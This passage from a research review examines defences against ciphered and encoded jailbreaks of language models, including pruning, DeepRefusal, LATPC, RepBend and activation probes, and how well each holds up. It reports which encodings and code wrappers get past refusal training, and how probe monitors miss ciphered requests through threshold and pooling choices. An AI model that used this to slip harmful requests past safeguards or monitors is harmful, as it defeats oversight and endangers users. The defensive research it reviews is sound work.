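A model may therefore recognise that an encoded request is harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of attack in readable text and found that recognising harm and refusing can fail separately. Optimised suffixes and adversarial templates mostly weakened the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the request look harmless to the model. They did not test encodings, so it's unclear which pattern an encoded request would follow.

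The harmfulness signal may not always survive. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested it on harmful requests that the models had accepted. The detector caught 93.9% of them on Llama 2 but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. By this measure, a large share of the accepted requests also looked harmless at the last token on the two newer models.

The signal was more stable when the model changed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. A defence that reads this signal might therefore work after refusal training has failed, if the encoded request produces the signal.

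The last token is also a less natural place to look for signs of harm in encoded text. In English it often completes a sentence, but a Base64 string may end in padding or a fragment of a word, and the model may not have finished decoding the string by then.

Harmfulness directions varied more between categories of harm than refusal directions did. This fits the earlier results on circuit breakers, in which representation rerouting protected poorly against categories missing from its training data. A defence that learns a few kinds of harmfulness in plain English may therefore fail on a ciphered request because of the cipher, the topic, or both.

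### The depth at which harm becomes readable

Even in plain text, harmfulness is hard to detect in the first layers. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) tracked harmfulness across the layers of models from four families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They fitted a separate harm direction at each layer, using a difference in means adjusted for variation within each group, and measured the cosine between that direction and the activation of the prompt's last token.

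On Llama-3.1-8B, values for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose steadily through the middle layers to about 0.4 or more near the end. Values for harmless prompts stayed near zero on average. The depth at which harm became recognisable also varied with the kind of harm. By Mohammad and Bayazıt's measure, it was about layer 7 for jailbreak prompts and about layer 19 for social stereotypes.

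They also trained a small classifier on how these values changed across layers. The table gives its F1 score on Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| What the classifier used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Layers 1–10 | 80.4 |
| Layers 11–21 | 84.2 |
| Layers 22–32 | 84.9 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 |
| All layers | 86.3 |
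| Random directions instead of harm directions | 77.2 |
| First token instead of last | 80.6 |

The last two rows make the absolute scores hard to interpret. Random directions can still carry some information about a prompt, so 77.2 is not the score of a classifier with no information about it. The first-token score of 80.6 is more troubling. In these models, a token's activation can't depend on later tokens, so the first one contains nothing about the rest of the request. This suggests that much of the classifier's performance comes from something other than the request's meaning, such as its opening or the mix of examples in the test. The rise across layers is plausible and appeared in all four model families, but this workshop paper is weak evidence about the exact depth.

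If decoding a cipher delays the signal by ten layers, harm that appears at layer 8 in plain text would appear at layer 18. Rerouting's adapters end at layer 20, so they would have only two more layers to act. The ten-layer delay is a guess. The refusal signal peaked later in Bashkir than in English, which seems to support the idea of a delay, but it peaked earlier in Tajik. Unfamiliar text may move the signal in either direction, so a developer can't protect against it simply by placing a defence in later layers.

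### Attacks that carry over between models

Other evidence comes from *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (June 2025), which examined 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models. An attack that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if it was strong on the first and if the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. Training one model on another's answers to harmless requests made their representations more alike, and attacks then transferred more often. This supports a causal link between similar representations and transfer, although such training may also change the model in other ways.

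The attacks in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* included ROT13 and text without vowels. Cipher-based prompts transferred between models far less often than prompts that asked the model to adopt a persona. The paper attributes the difference to how models represent text. On this account, natural-language attacks exploit features that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

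A simpler explanation is that many of the models couldn't read the ciphers, just as no model in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* could decode ROT13. An attack in ROT13 would then fail to carry over to models that couldn't decode it, even if every model that could decode it represented the harm identically. Text without vowels is not strictly an encoding, because removing letters loses information and the model has to guess the missing ones.

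The study also compared representations between models, whereas a defence against encodings needs a single model to represent two forms of the same request similarly. Two models could represent plain English alike while both represent Base64 differently from it. Low transfer between models does suggest that a developer shouldn't expect a result for a cipher on one model to hold on another.

### From translations to ciphers

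Pretraining data contains a German word in thousands of contexts, often in texts on the same subjects as its English equivalent, so a model can learn its meaning without translating it. Most ciphers appear far too rarely for that, so a model may have to recover a ciphered word's original letters before it can identify the word.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested whether an existing harm probe worked on five ciphers that are uncommon in pretraining text. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on ciphered conversations and on examples that explained the encoding and decoding rules. German and Thai needed no comparable preparation. Success after such training would show that a model can learn to represent a cipher much as it represents English, but not that a model without it already does.

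Base64 falls between a language and a rare cipher, because it is common on web pages but much of it encodes images, keys and other data instead of sentences. Look-alike characters leave most of an English sentence unchanged, so the model has to recover only some of its words. A result for one of these formats is weak evidence about the others, and good results in German are weak evidence about all of them.

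Bashkir and Tajik are probably better comparisons for a cipher than German is, because the model was trained on less text in them and its refusals are much weaker. The comparison is still limited, because the model may have learned enough Tajik to interpret a request without learning to treat it as harmful, whereas it may be unable to interpret a request in cipher at all.

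## Later defences and their tests on encoded prompts

Results in German or Tajik are only indirect evidence of how well a defence works on ciphers. A direct test compares a model's answers, with and without the defence, to harmful requests in a held-out encoding. Such a test shows little unless the undefended model can decode the requests and often answers them harmfully.

Researchers have published many successors to circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT), but usually test them on readable text. The most direct test on Base64 comes from a study that mainly investigated how models produce harmful answers.

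### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes how to weaken a model's ability to write harmful answers by pruning (setting selected weights to zero). Representation rerouting (RR) relies on adapters that have to respond to harmful text, whereas pruned weights stay at zero for every input, so pruning does not require detecting an encoded request. Pruning should therefore also work on a held-out encoding if the model depends on the same weights to answer encoded requests.

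The researchers removed the model's refusals, gave it 412 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, and recorded its answers. They then scored each weight $W$ by

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

averaged over the examples. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives the harmful answer a low probability. Setting $W$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. With a gradient of 0.2, removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely, so the researchers left such weights alone.

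Many weights that help a model write harmful answers help it write any answer, so the researchers also scored the weights on 412 harmless instructions and answers, and did not prune the weights that mattered most for these. They chose the cut-offs using separate examples, to keep harmfulness low without losing much accuracy on trivia questions. They pruned only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

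The pruned models usually refused even when given the opening of a harmful answer. When the researchers also removed the refusals, the models often produced incoherent text. Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect, so the result depends on which weights are pruned.

Pruning also transferred well between types of harm. The researchers selected weights using one category of harm and tested the model on another, after removing examples that belonged to both. Pruning weights selected on malware, for instance, substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. RR, by contrast, had protected poorly outside its training categories. The two studies used different models and measures, but the comparison suggests that different types of harmful answers share more internal mechanisms than RR's adapters learned to respond to.

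The weights behind harmful answers are also spread through the model. Pruning five to seven consecutive layers was enough to remove refusal, but no range that short had a comparable effect on harmful generation. This spread could help with encoded text, because a request that the model decodes late would still pass through some of the pruned layers.

Pruning leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer harmful requests. Examples of compliance in the prompt could also weaken the protection. With 16 of them, pruned Llama-3.1-8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the unpruned model's 0.218. The two pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 with any number of examples.

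### The Base64 test

The researchers encoded 150 requests from HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, in Base64. The pruning data was in plain text, so Base64 was a held-out encoding. They left out Llama-3.1-8B, which can't decode Base64, and ROT13, which none of the models can decode. The table also gives scores for plain English requests from the same collection, which served as a control in a separate translation test.

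| Model and format | Average harmfulness, before pruning | Average harmfulness, after pruning | Answers scoring above 0.3, before pruning | Answers scoring above 0.3, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain | 0.088 | 0.011 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Base64 | 0.139 | 0.016 | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, plain | 0.095 | 0.013 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Base64 | 0.112 | 0.027 | 17.8% | 3.1% |

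On the 14B model, about 31 of the 150 answers scored above 0.3 before pruning and about 3 did afterwards. On the 32B model, the count fell from about 27 to 5. These drops are much larger than the variation between the three runs.

Pruning reduced the 14B model's average harmfulness by about 88% in both plain English and Base64. It reduced the 32B model's average by 86% in plain English and 76% in Base64. The effect of pruning is therefore reasonably close to invariant to encoding, and these reductions are better evidence of that than the Base64 scores alone.

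But the attack was weak even before pruning. Base64 raised average harmfulness only slightly above the plain-English level, and most of the harm came from a few answers. The test therefore doesn't show how well pruning would work on a model that readily answers harmful requests in Base64. The researchers could have tested this by removing the models' refusals before sending the encoded requests. In plain text, the unpruned Qwen models scored about 0.65 with their refusals removed and the start of a harmful answer supplied, and pruning reduced that score by more than 90%.

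The lower Base64 scores might also reflect lost ability or extra caution. Pruning affected instruction-following more than any other general ability, and weaker instruction-following might also make a model worse at answering encoded requests. Pruning also made the models more cautious about harmless financial questions. Llama refused 70.1% of them, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still refused fewer than 2%, though the 14B model apologised before answering 73.0% of them. A general habit of refusing is therefore unlikely to explain the Qwen results, but the study reports no tests on harmless Base64 requests that could rule it out.

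### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

An encoded request may fail to activate a model's refusal direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, simulate this failure during training. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction from some of the model's activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. For the activation $h_{l,t}$ at layer $l$ and token $t$, the edit is

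$$h'_{l,t}=h_{l,t}-Q_l M_{l,t}\,\hat r(\hat r^\top h_{l,t}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction with length 1. $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so on average the method removes the direction at a quarter of the layer and token positions. Xie and colleagues also start some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and train the model to refuse from there. Unlike LAT, the method doesn't search for a damaging shift, because it calculates the refusal direction once before training.

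DeepRefusal, RR and LAT were tested against CodeAttack, which presents a harmful request as a programming task. The code wrapper takes the request out of ordinary prose, though it is not strictly an encoding. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs).

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 49.0% | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| Refusal training | 58.8% | 0.4% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
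| RR | 45.7% | 42.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| LAT | 49.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 0.0% | 73.5% | 0.0% |

Without the wrapper, the RR and LAT models gave harmful answers to at most 0.4% of requests. But on Llama-3, both defences failed on almost half of the wrapped requests. RR did much better on Mistral and Gemma, but on Llama-2 it was far worse than ordinary refusal training, so acting on activations does not guarantee better protection in an unfamiliar format.

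DeepRefusal almost completely stopped the attack on three models but had little effect on Mistral. This may be because Mistral had less refusal behaviour to build on. Without any added defence, it answered 36.7% of the plain harmful requests, compared with 4.2% or less for the other three models.

On Llama-3, removing the refusal direction clearly lowered the attack success rate. Training on the same data without removing it left the rate at 46.7%. When Xie and colleagues set both probabilities to 0.1, the rate fell to 14.0%, and at 0.3 it fell to 0.8%. Llama-3 can therefore learn to refuse code-wrapped requests without seeing any in training, by relying less on the refusal direction. However, a cipher might leave fewer other signs of harm for the model to use.

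The training also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 20.0% without the removal to 28.5% with a removal probability of 0.5, and to 49.5% when the removal happened everywhere. All of these requests were in ordinary text, so the test didn't measure whether the model also refuses harmless programming tasks in CodeAttack's format. Some of the protection against CodeAttack could come from refusing tasks in that format whether or not they are harmful.

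Xie and colleagues also report that RR badly damaged Llama-3's mathematical ability, but the result is probably a copying error. Their scores for RR on Llama-3, 58.82 for general knowledge and 42.84 for mathematics, are identical to their scores for RR on Mistral.

### A calibration step for unwanted refusals

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, January 2025) introduced LATPC, which also estimates the effect of an attack instead of searching for it. At selected layers, Yi and colleagues calculate the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. They keep the components that vary least between examples, subtract them from the activations on harmful requests, and train the model to refuse.

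This training also leads the model to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. To correct for this, LATPC edits activations while the model is running. At each layer, a linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$ estimates the probability that a request belongs to this harmless but harmful-sounding group. If the probability is above a threshold $P_0$, LATPC moves the activation $h$ by the shortest distance that brings it down to the threshold:

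$$\tilde h=h+\delta\frac{w}{\|w\|},\qquad \delta=\frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}-w^\top h-b}{\|w\|}.$$

With the invented values $w=(0.6,0.8)$, $b=0$, $P_0=0.05$ and $h=(4,2)$, the classifier's total is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. The formula gives $\delta\approx-6.94$, which moves the activation to about (−0.17, −3.56) and lowers the probability to 5%.

The step could be risky for encoded text. Yi and colleagues trained the classifier only on harmless requests, some of which sounded harmful, so it never learned to leave actually harmful ones unedited. If an encoded harmful request triggered the edit, the edit could make the request look more harmless. Even in plain text, the effect on safety varied. Against the strongest attack, calibration lowered the ASR on Llama-3-8B from 67.9% to 13.8% but raised it on Mistral-7B from 10.7% to 26.4%.

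The main tests used five attacks and a no-attack condition. All five attacks rely on adversarial wording or optimised text, and none encodes the prompt. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the six conditions on Llama-3-8B, along with refusals of harmless requests from OR-Bench.

| Defence | HarmBench requests | AdvBench requests | Unwanted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 34.9% | 10.0% |
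| Targeted LAT | 5.1% | 16.8% | 44.6% |
| LATPC | 5.2% | 15.5% | 26.2% |

LATPC was therefore about as robust as targeted LAT, and its main advantage was fewer unwanted refusals. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives LATPC's rate of unwanted refusals as 36.2% with calibration and 52.3% without it.

### Changing how activations move

RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, is a closer relative of RR. It also trains adapters to change activations on harmful text and preserve them on harmless text, but with a different loss:

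$$L=\tfrac12\|v_s\|_2-\alpha\|v_u\|_2-\beta\,C+\gamma\,K.$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_u$ are the changes in activation on safe and unsafe text, and $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the new activations on different unsafe prompts. $K$ measures how far the model's predictions on safe text have moved from the original ones. The coefficients $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms.

For an original activation of (3, 4), RR's loss is the same at (4, −3) and (8, −6), but RepBend's loss is lower at (8, −6) because it is farther from the original activation (11.2 versus 7.1). The $C$ term also encourages similar activations across unsafe prompts, to make refusals more consistent.

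RepBend worked best when applied from layer 20 onwards. Applying it this late might suit requests that the model decodes too late for RR's adapters, but this is a guess, because Yousefpour and colleagues don't report separate results for encoded requests.

Over eight sets of harmful requests and attacks, RepBend's average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 3.1%, compared with 8.0% for the released RR model. On Mistral-7B, the averages were 3.3% for RepBend and 11.7% for RR. The attack on input embeddings succeeded 21.7% of the time against the released RR version of Mistral, although Schwinn and Geisler had reached 100% on the same model, so RepBend's 2.5% on that attack may also underestimate what a stronger attacker could do.

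*X-Boundary* (2025) addresses a different weakness. A defended model can mistake harmless requests for harmful ones when their activations are similar, so the method explicitly trains the model to separate the two groups. It aims to stop multi-turn jailbreaks without increasing unwanted refusals. A clearer boundary in plain text would help with ciphers only if ciphered requests also fell on the correct sides of it.

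In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) examined why refusal depends on so few directions and, in a one-billion-parameter model, linked this to training on refusals that begin the same way. Training on more varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made it harder to remove by editing activations. An encoded request might then have to avoid activating several directions to escape refusal, but resistance to activation editing doesn't show that this happens.

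### The direct tests together

The table lists the tests on Base64 and code wrappers, along with Chen and colleagues' test of targeted LAT on encryption mixed with code.

| Defence and model | Format | Held out? | Could the model decode it? | Result without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, Qwen2.5-14B | Base64 | Yes | Yes, accuracy not given | 20.9% to 2.0% of answers above the harm threshold |
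| Pruning, Qwen2.5-32B | Base64 | Yes | Yes, accuracy not given | 17.8% to 3.1% of answers above the harm threshold |
| Pruning, Llama-3.1-8B | Base64 | Yes | No | Excluded |
| RR, four models | Code wrapper | Yes | Probably, given the undefended ASR | ASR of 49.0–89.6% to 9.8–45.7% |
| LAT, Llama-3-8B | Code wrapper | Yes | Probably, given the undefended ASR | ASR of 87.1% to 49.2% |
| DeepRefusal, three models | Code wrapper | Yes | Probably, given the undefended ASR | ASR of 49.0–89.6% to 0.0–0.2% |
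| DeepRefusal, Mistral-7B | Code wrapper | Yes | Probably, given the undefended ASR | ASR of 86.5% to 73.5% |
| Targeted LAT, three models | Encryption with code | Unclear | Unclear | Harmfulness scores 12–15% lower |

Only the table's Base64 rows test an encoding on its own, and they don't include RR or LAT. No row covers a letter cipher or ASCII art, and the irregular spelling that Hughes and colleagues used on Cygnet is not an encoding. Other results may exist, and public benchmarks such as *StructTransform* (2025) could make further tests easier.

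The most successful attacks in the table are not the clearest cases of encoding. CodeAttack succeeded often enough on undefended models to reveal large differences between defences, but it changes the task as well as the form of the text. Base64 changes only the form, but the Qwen models gave few harmful answers to Base64 prompts even before pruning. A more decisive test would apply RR, LAT and pruning to the same model, using encoded prompts that the model decodes reliably and, without a defence, often answers harmfully.

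## Reading harmful intent from activations on ciphered text

An attack success rate shows whether a defence changed a model's answers, but not whether the model represented a ciphered request as harmful. A probe tests this more directly and leaves the model unchanged, so a researcher can apply the same probe to a request in plain text and in cipher. Zou and colleagues trained probes in 2024 but didn't try them on ciphers. Two later studies did, and both report that probes detected harm in ciphers they weren't trained on. The two studies disagree about whether a probe trained only on plain text can do this.

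### From activations to an alarm

With learned weights $w$ and a learned constant $b$, a linear probe turns the activation $h_t$ at token $t$ into a score $z_t$ and then a probability $p_t$:

$$z_t=w^\top h_t+b,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 to about 88%.

The developer can take the activation from one layer or join the activations from several layers into one longer vector. On plain text, the choice of layer may matter little. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that probes on early layers and on final layers both reached an AUROC of about 90% before the model had written any of its answer. But a probe on an early layer could reach that score by detecting alarming words, which a cipher removes.

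The simplest monitor scores only the last token of the request. Others score every token and pool the scores into one number. The next table uses invented scores for two requests of eight tokens each, with an alarm threshold of 2.

| Request | Token scores | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average of three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one alarming word | −2, −2, 7, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | −0.9 | 7 | 1 |
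| Short harmful passage in harmless text | −2, −2, −2, 3, 3, 3, −2, −2 | −0.1 | 3 | 3 |

Of the three methods, only averaging the scores of three neighbouring tokens classifies both texts correctly. Averaging across all tokens misses the harmful passage, and using the highest-scoring token wrongly flags the harmless request.

Real probes show the same trade-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged all tokens missed 70.48% of the requests modified with known jailbreaks. Taking the highest value of a moving average instead cut the misses to 2.95%, but raised false alarms on 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, up from 8.20%. The probe selected for further tests uses a small neural network and takes the highest weighted average over ten neighbouring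 tokens. It missed 2.41% of the modified requests and raised false alarms on 11.48% of the harmless conversations.

Pooling matters for ciphered text because a cipher changes how many tokens each word takes. When a cipher writes letters as ASCII codes, "hello" becomes 104_101_108_108_111. A window of 16 tokens covers about a dozen words in plain English but perhaps only one or two in that cipher.

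The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic, so they counted each one as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They set their thresholds using readable text. If a cipher lowers every score, the same threshold will miss harmful requests even when the probe still ranks them above harmless ones.

### Three unseen ciphers

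When a company lets customers fine-tune its models, a customer could abuse the service to obtain a model that answers harmful requests in cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., August 2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem, called CIFR. It contains versions of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned for ordinary purposes and versions fine-tuned for harmful use, each with its own cipher.

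The probe uses the activation of the last token at layer 32 of 80. Youstra and colleagues trained a single probe on activations from many of the fine-tuned versions together, which they consider essential for it to work on new ciphers. Its training included four ciphers: ASCII codes, two random letter substitutions, and a cipher that hides the message in lines of verse. Three others appeared only in the test: another random substitution, a second verse cipher, and a Polybius square, which replaces letters with their coordinates in a grid. The Polybius square belongs to a family of ciphers absent from the training.

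The table gives the share of harmful requests that each monitor detected in the unseen ciphers.

| Monitor | Random substitution | Verse | Polybius square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, asked to judge the input | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Separate Claude model | 100.0% | 80.7% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Youstra and colleagues claim over 99% accuracy, which is correct as an average over all seven ciphers, but the average for the three unseen ciphers is 98.5%. The lowest score is on the random substitution cipher, although its family was in the training data, so resemblance to the training ciphers doesn't explain why accuracy differs between ciphers.

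The probe has a clear advantage on verse, which looks like ordinary text, but both prompted monitors did slightly better on the other two unseen ciphers. The monitors had instructions to reject encrypted messages, so they could score well by noticing the cipher without decoding it. Kramár and colleagues cite the study as evidence that probes defend better than language models against ciphers. The scores don't support this for visibly scrambled text, but they do for verse, including the verse cipher in the training data, on which the separate Claude model detected only 45.8%.

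### Harm, cipher or fine-tuned model

The probe may also have responded partly to the cipher. Every ciphered request in CIFR's test was harmful, because Youstra and colleagues did not define a harmless use for their harmful fine-tunes. A detector that flagged all ciphered text would therefore have scored 100% on every cipher.

The training data has the same gap. Its harmful examples were in cipher and came from models fine-tuned for harmful use, while its harmless examples were in plain text and came from models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. Harm, cipher and type of model varied together, so the probe could have relied on any of them.

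The probe probably does more than detect ciphers. The benchmark also tests the ordinary models on harmful requests in plain text, and the probe's accuracy on each of those models was at least 99.6%. But a linear probe adds up evidence from different features, so it could give a high score to harmful plain text because of one feature and to any cipher because of another, even if the model represented harm differently in plain and ciphered text.

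The same doubt affects the experiment on training data. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unseen ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved it greatly, and each further family helped a little more. Youstra and colleagues conclude that the probe learns a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher. But the added examples were all harmful, so the same improvement would appear if the probe had learned to treat ciphers as suspicious. In that case, it might flag everything sent by a customer who fine-tunes a model on an encoded format for legitimate reasons.

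Youstra and colleagues suggest that operators could reduce the effect of such errors by using two thresholds. They would reject anything above the higher threshold and send anything between the two for further review.

### A hundred directions

Youstra and colleagues also asked how many directions carry the signal. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The AUROC stayed almost unchanged through about the first 100 removals and remained above chance until about the 300th.

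There is a precedent for finding a hundred directions for harm. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work that found over 800 orthogonal directions, each of which made a model write code. By contrast, Arditi and colleagues had found that removing a single direction was enough to stop a model refusing. Youstra and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a subspace and that a defence acting on one direction could miss the rest.

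Because the data is confounded, the result may reflect differences unrelated to harm. Ciphered text from one group of models differs from plain text from another group in many ways, so many directions would separate the two even if only a few were related to harm.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Youstra and colleagues added them to the model's activations one at a time. Large shifts made the model comply with a harmful request it had refused, while its answer to a harmless request stayed much the same. But in their printed examples for the first direction, large shifts of either sign led to compliance, and small ones left the refusal in place. If the direction measured harmfulness, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. The result looks more like a general disruption of refusal, and a comparison with random directions of the same size would help settle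 the question.

### A probe trained before the model learned the ciphers

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) avoided much of this confounding by training probes only on plain text, so the probes had no ciphered examples from which to learn that ciphers are suspicious. The paper trained them using the original Llama-3.1-8B, then applied them without retraining to ciphered text, both with that model and with versions that had learned the cipher.

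The researchers designed their main probe to reduce false alarms on harmless discussions of biology, where a single technical term can push a token's score very high. The probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens. In training, its overall score is the average of the eight highest windows, so one alarming word has less influence. The loss also penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda(1-y)\,V.$$

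$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the overall score, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. $V$ is the variance of the window scores, weighted toward suspicious windows, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. The factor $(1-y)$ removes the penalty from harmful exchanges, where the evidence may appear in separate places.

The table gives AUROCs for this probe and for a simpler one that averages scores over all tokens, giving high scores more weight.

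| Cipher | Main probe, before the model learned the cipher | Main probe, after | Simpler probe, before | Simpler probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII codes | 61.26% | 97.97% | 63.18% | 98.03% |
| Letters reordered within words | 61.95% | 98.78% | 59.27% | 98.58% |
| Polybius square | 61.49% | 97.07% | 61.24% | 96.58% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 64.17% | 98.94% | 60.98% | 98.83% |
| Random letter substitution | 61.50% | 98.72% | 57.00% | 98.66% |

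The main probe reached 99.90% on plain text. The best result on ciphers is 98.85% in the paper's summary but 98.94% in its detailed results.

Before the model learned the ciphers, the scores were a little above 50%. A difference in length alone could produce such scores, as it did on Zhang and colleagues' prompts. After the model had learned a cipher, the unchanged probe separated harmful from harmless text almost as well as in plain English. This is the best evidence so far that a model which can decode a cipher represents harm in ciphered text much as it does in plain text. It also shows that a failed probe can be misleading, because the earlier scores came from a model that could not read the text. The simpler probe did nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on the new loss.

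The probe still makes many more ranking errors on ciphers than on plain text. Its plain-text AUROC of 99.90% means that it wrongly ranks 1 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless examples, compared with 11 to 29 in 1,000 on the ciphers. A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that operators need. On two biology tests in plain text, the main probe averaged an AUROC of 98.21%, but only 82.15% on a version of the measure limited to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. He et al. report only the ordinary AUROC for ciphers.

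The paper describes enciphering the user's text but doesn't state outright that this included the harmless examples. If those stayed in plain text, some of the separation between harmful and harmless examples could come from the cipher. This is less likely because the probe's scores were low before the model learned the ciphers, so unfamiliar text alone did not strongly raise them. Training on a cipher could still have changed how the model represented ciphered text in general.

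It is also unclear whether the probe scored any enciphered answers. There were probably no harmful answers in readable English, because a probe with an AUROC of 99.90% on plain text should have detected them from the start.

### Is plain text enough?

The two studies seem to contradict each other, since training on plain text worked poorly in CIFR but was nearly sufficient in the study by He and colleagues. The two studies' designs differ in several ways.

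| | CIFR | Segment-coherence study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layers | Layer 32 | All layers |
| Tokens | Last token | All tokens, pooled |
| Text | Input; also collected activations on completions | Exchanges, with the user's text in cipher |
| Ciphers in the probe's training | Four in the main probe, none in the plain-text version | None |
| Harmless text in cipher | None | Not stated outright |
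| Measure on ciphers | Share of harmful requests detected | AUROC |
| How the model learned the cipher | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

The ciphers explain little of the difference, because both studies included ASCII codes, a Polybius square and random letter substitution. Model size should have favoured CIFR. Youstra and colleagues chose a 70-billion-parameter model because smaller ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, were much worse at answering science questions in cipher. The result on the 8B model suggests that recognising a harmful topic in cipher takes less ability than answering a difficult question in cipher.

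The measures could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose a probe trained on plain text has a threshold of 0 and gives these average scores, with little variation around them:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | −4 | 4 |
| Cipher | −7 | −1 |

On ciphered text, the probe ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, which gives an AUROC of 100%. But every harmful request scores below the threshold, so the probe detects none of them. CIFR would record this as a failure, while He and colleagues would record it as a success. Lowering the threshold to −2 would fix the problem in this example, but real scores overlap, and a lower threshold would cause more false alarms on plain text. Choosing a good threshold for ciphers also requires harmless ciphered examples, which CIFR lacks.

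The choice of tokens may matter too, because a probe that pools all tokens doesn't rely on the last one alone. The CIFR probe did work on the last token once its training data included ciphers, so that token contained a usable signal, although the signal might have been the use of a cipher rather than harmful intent.

Layer choice is a weaker explanation. Youstra et al. found that most middle layers worked about as well as layer 32, and results were poorer only near the start and end of the model. He et al. found larger differences within layers. On plain text about chemical weapons, probes on the output of a layer's feed-forward network did much better than probes on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. They used attention outputs for the biology probes because those worked best on Llama in that domain.

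He et al. also had an easier detection task in some respects. Their exchanges about weapons averaged around 3,000 tokens, and their cipher test covered only biological harm. CIFR's requests were shorter and covered many kinds of harm.

Other evidence, from readable rather than ciphered text, makes it plausible that a probe can generalise far beyond its training text. In the same paper, He and colleagues trained a version of their probe only on English. It reached an AUROC of 99.88% on English and 99.66% on other languages. Adding other languages to the training data raised the latter only to 99.74%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which researchers fitted a probe to simple pairs of prompts about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe detected a hidden behaviour triggered by a date, although its training data included neither the trigger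 nor the behaviour.

On balance, the segment-coherence study is better evidence about how the model represents harm, because its probe could not have learned to associate ciphers with harm. CIFR's measure is closer to what an operator needs, since an operator must set a threshold before requests arrive. A developer could reasonably expect a plain-text probe to pick up some signs of harm in a cipher the model knows well, but the plain-text threshold may not work. Reporting both AUROC and detection at that threshold, on harmful and harmless text in the same cipher, would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different measures.

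### Fine-tuning compared with instructions in a prompt

Both studies taught models their ciphers by fine-tuning. Someone who sends a ciphered request through a chat window usually can't fine-tune the model, so they have to use a cipher it already knows or explain the rules in the prompt.

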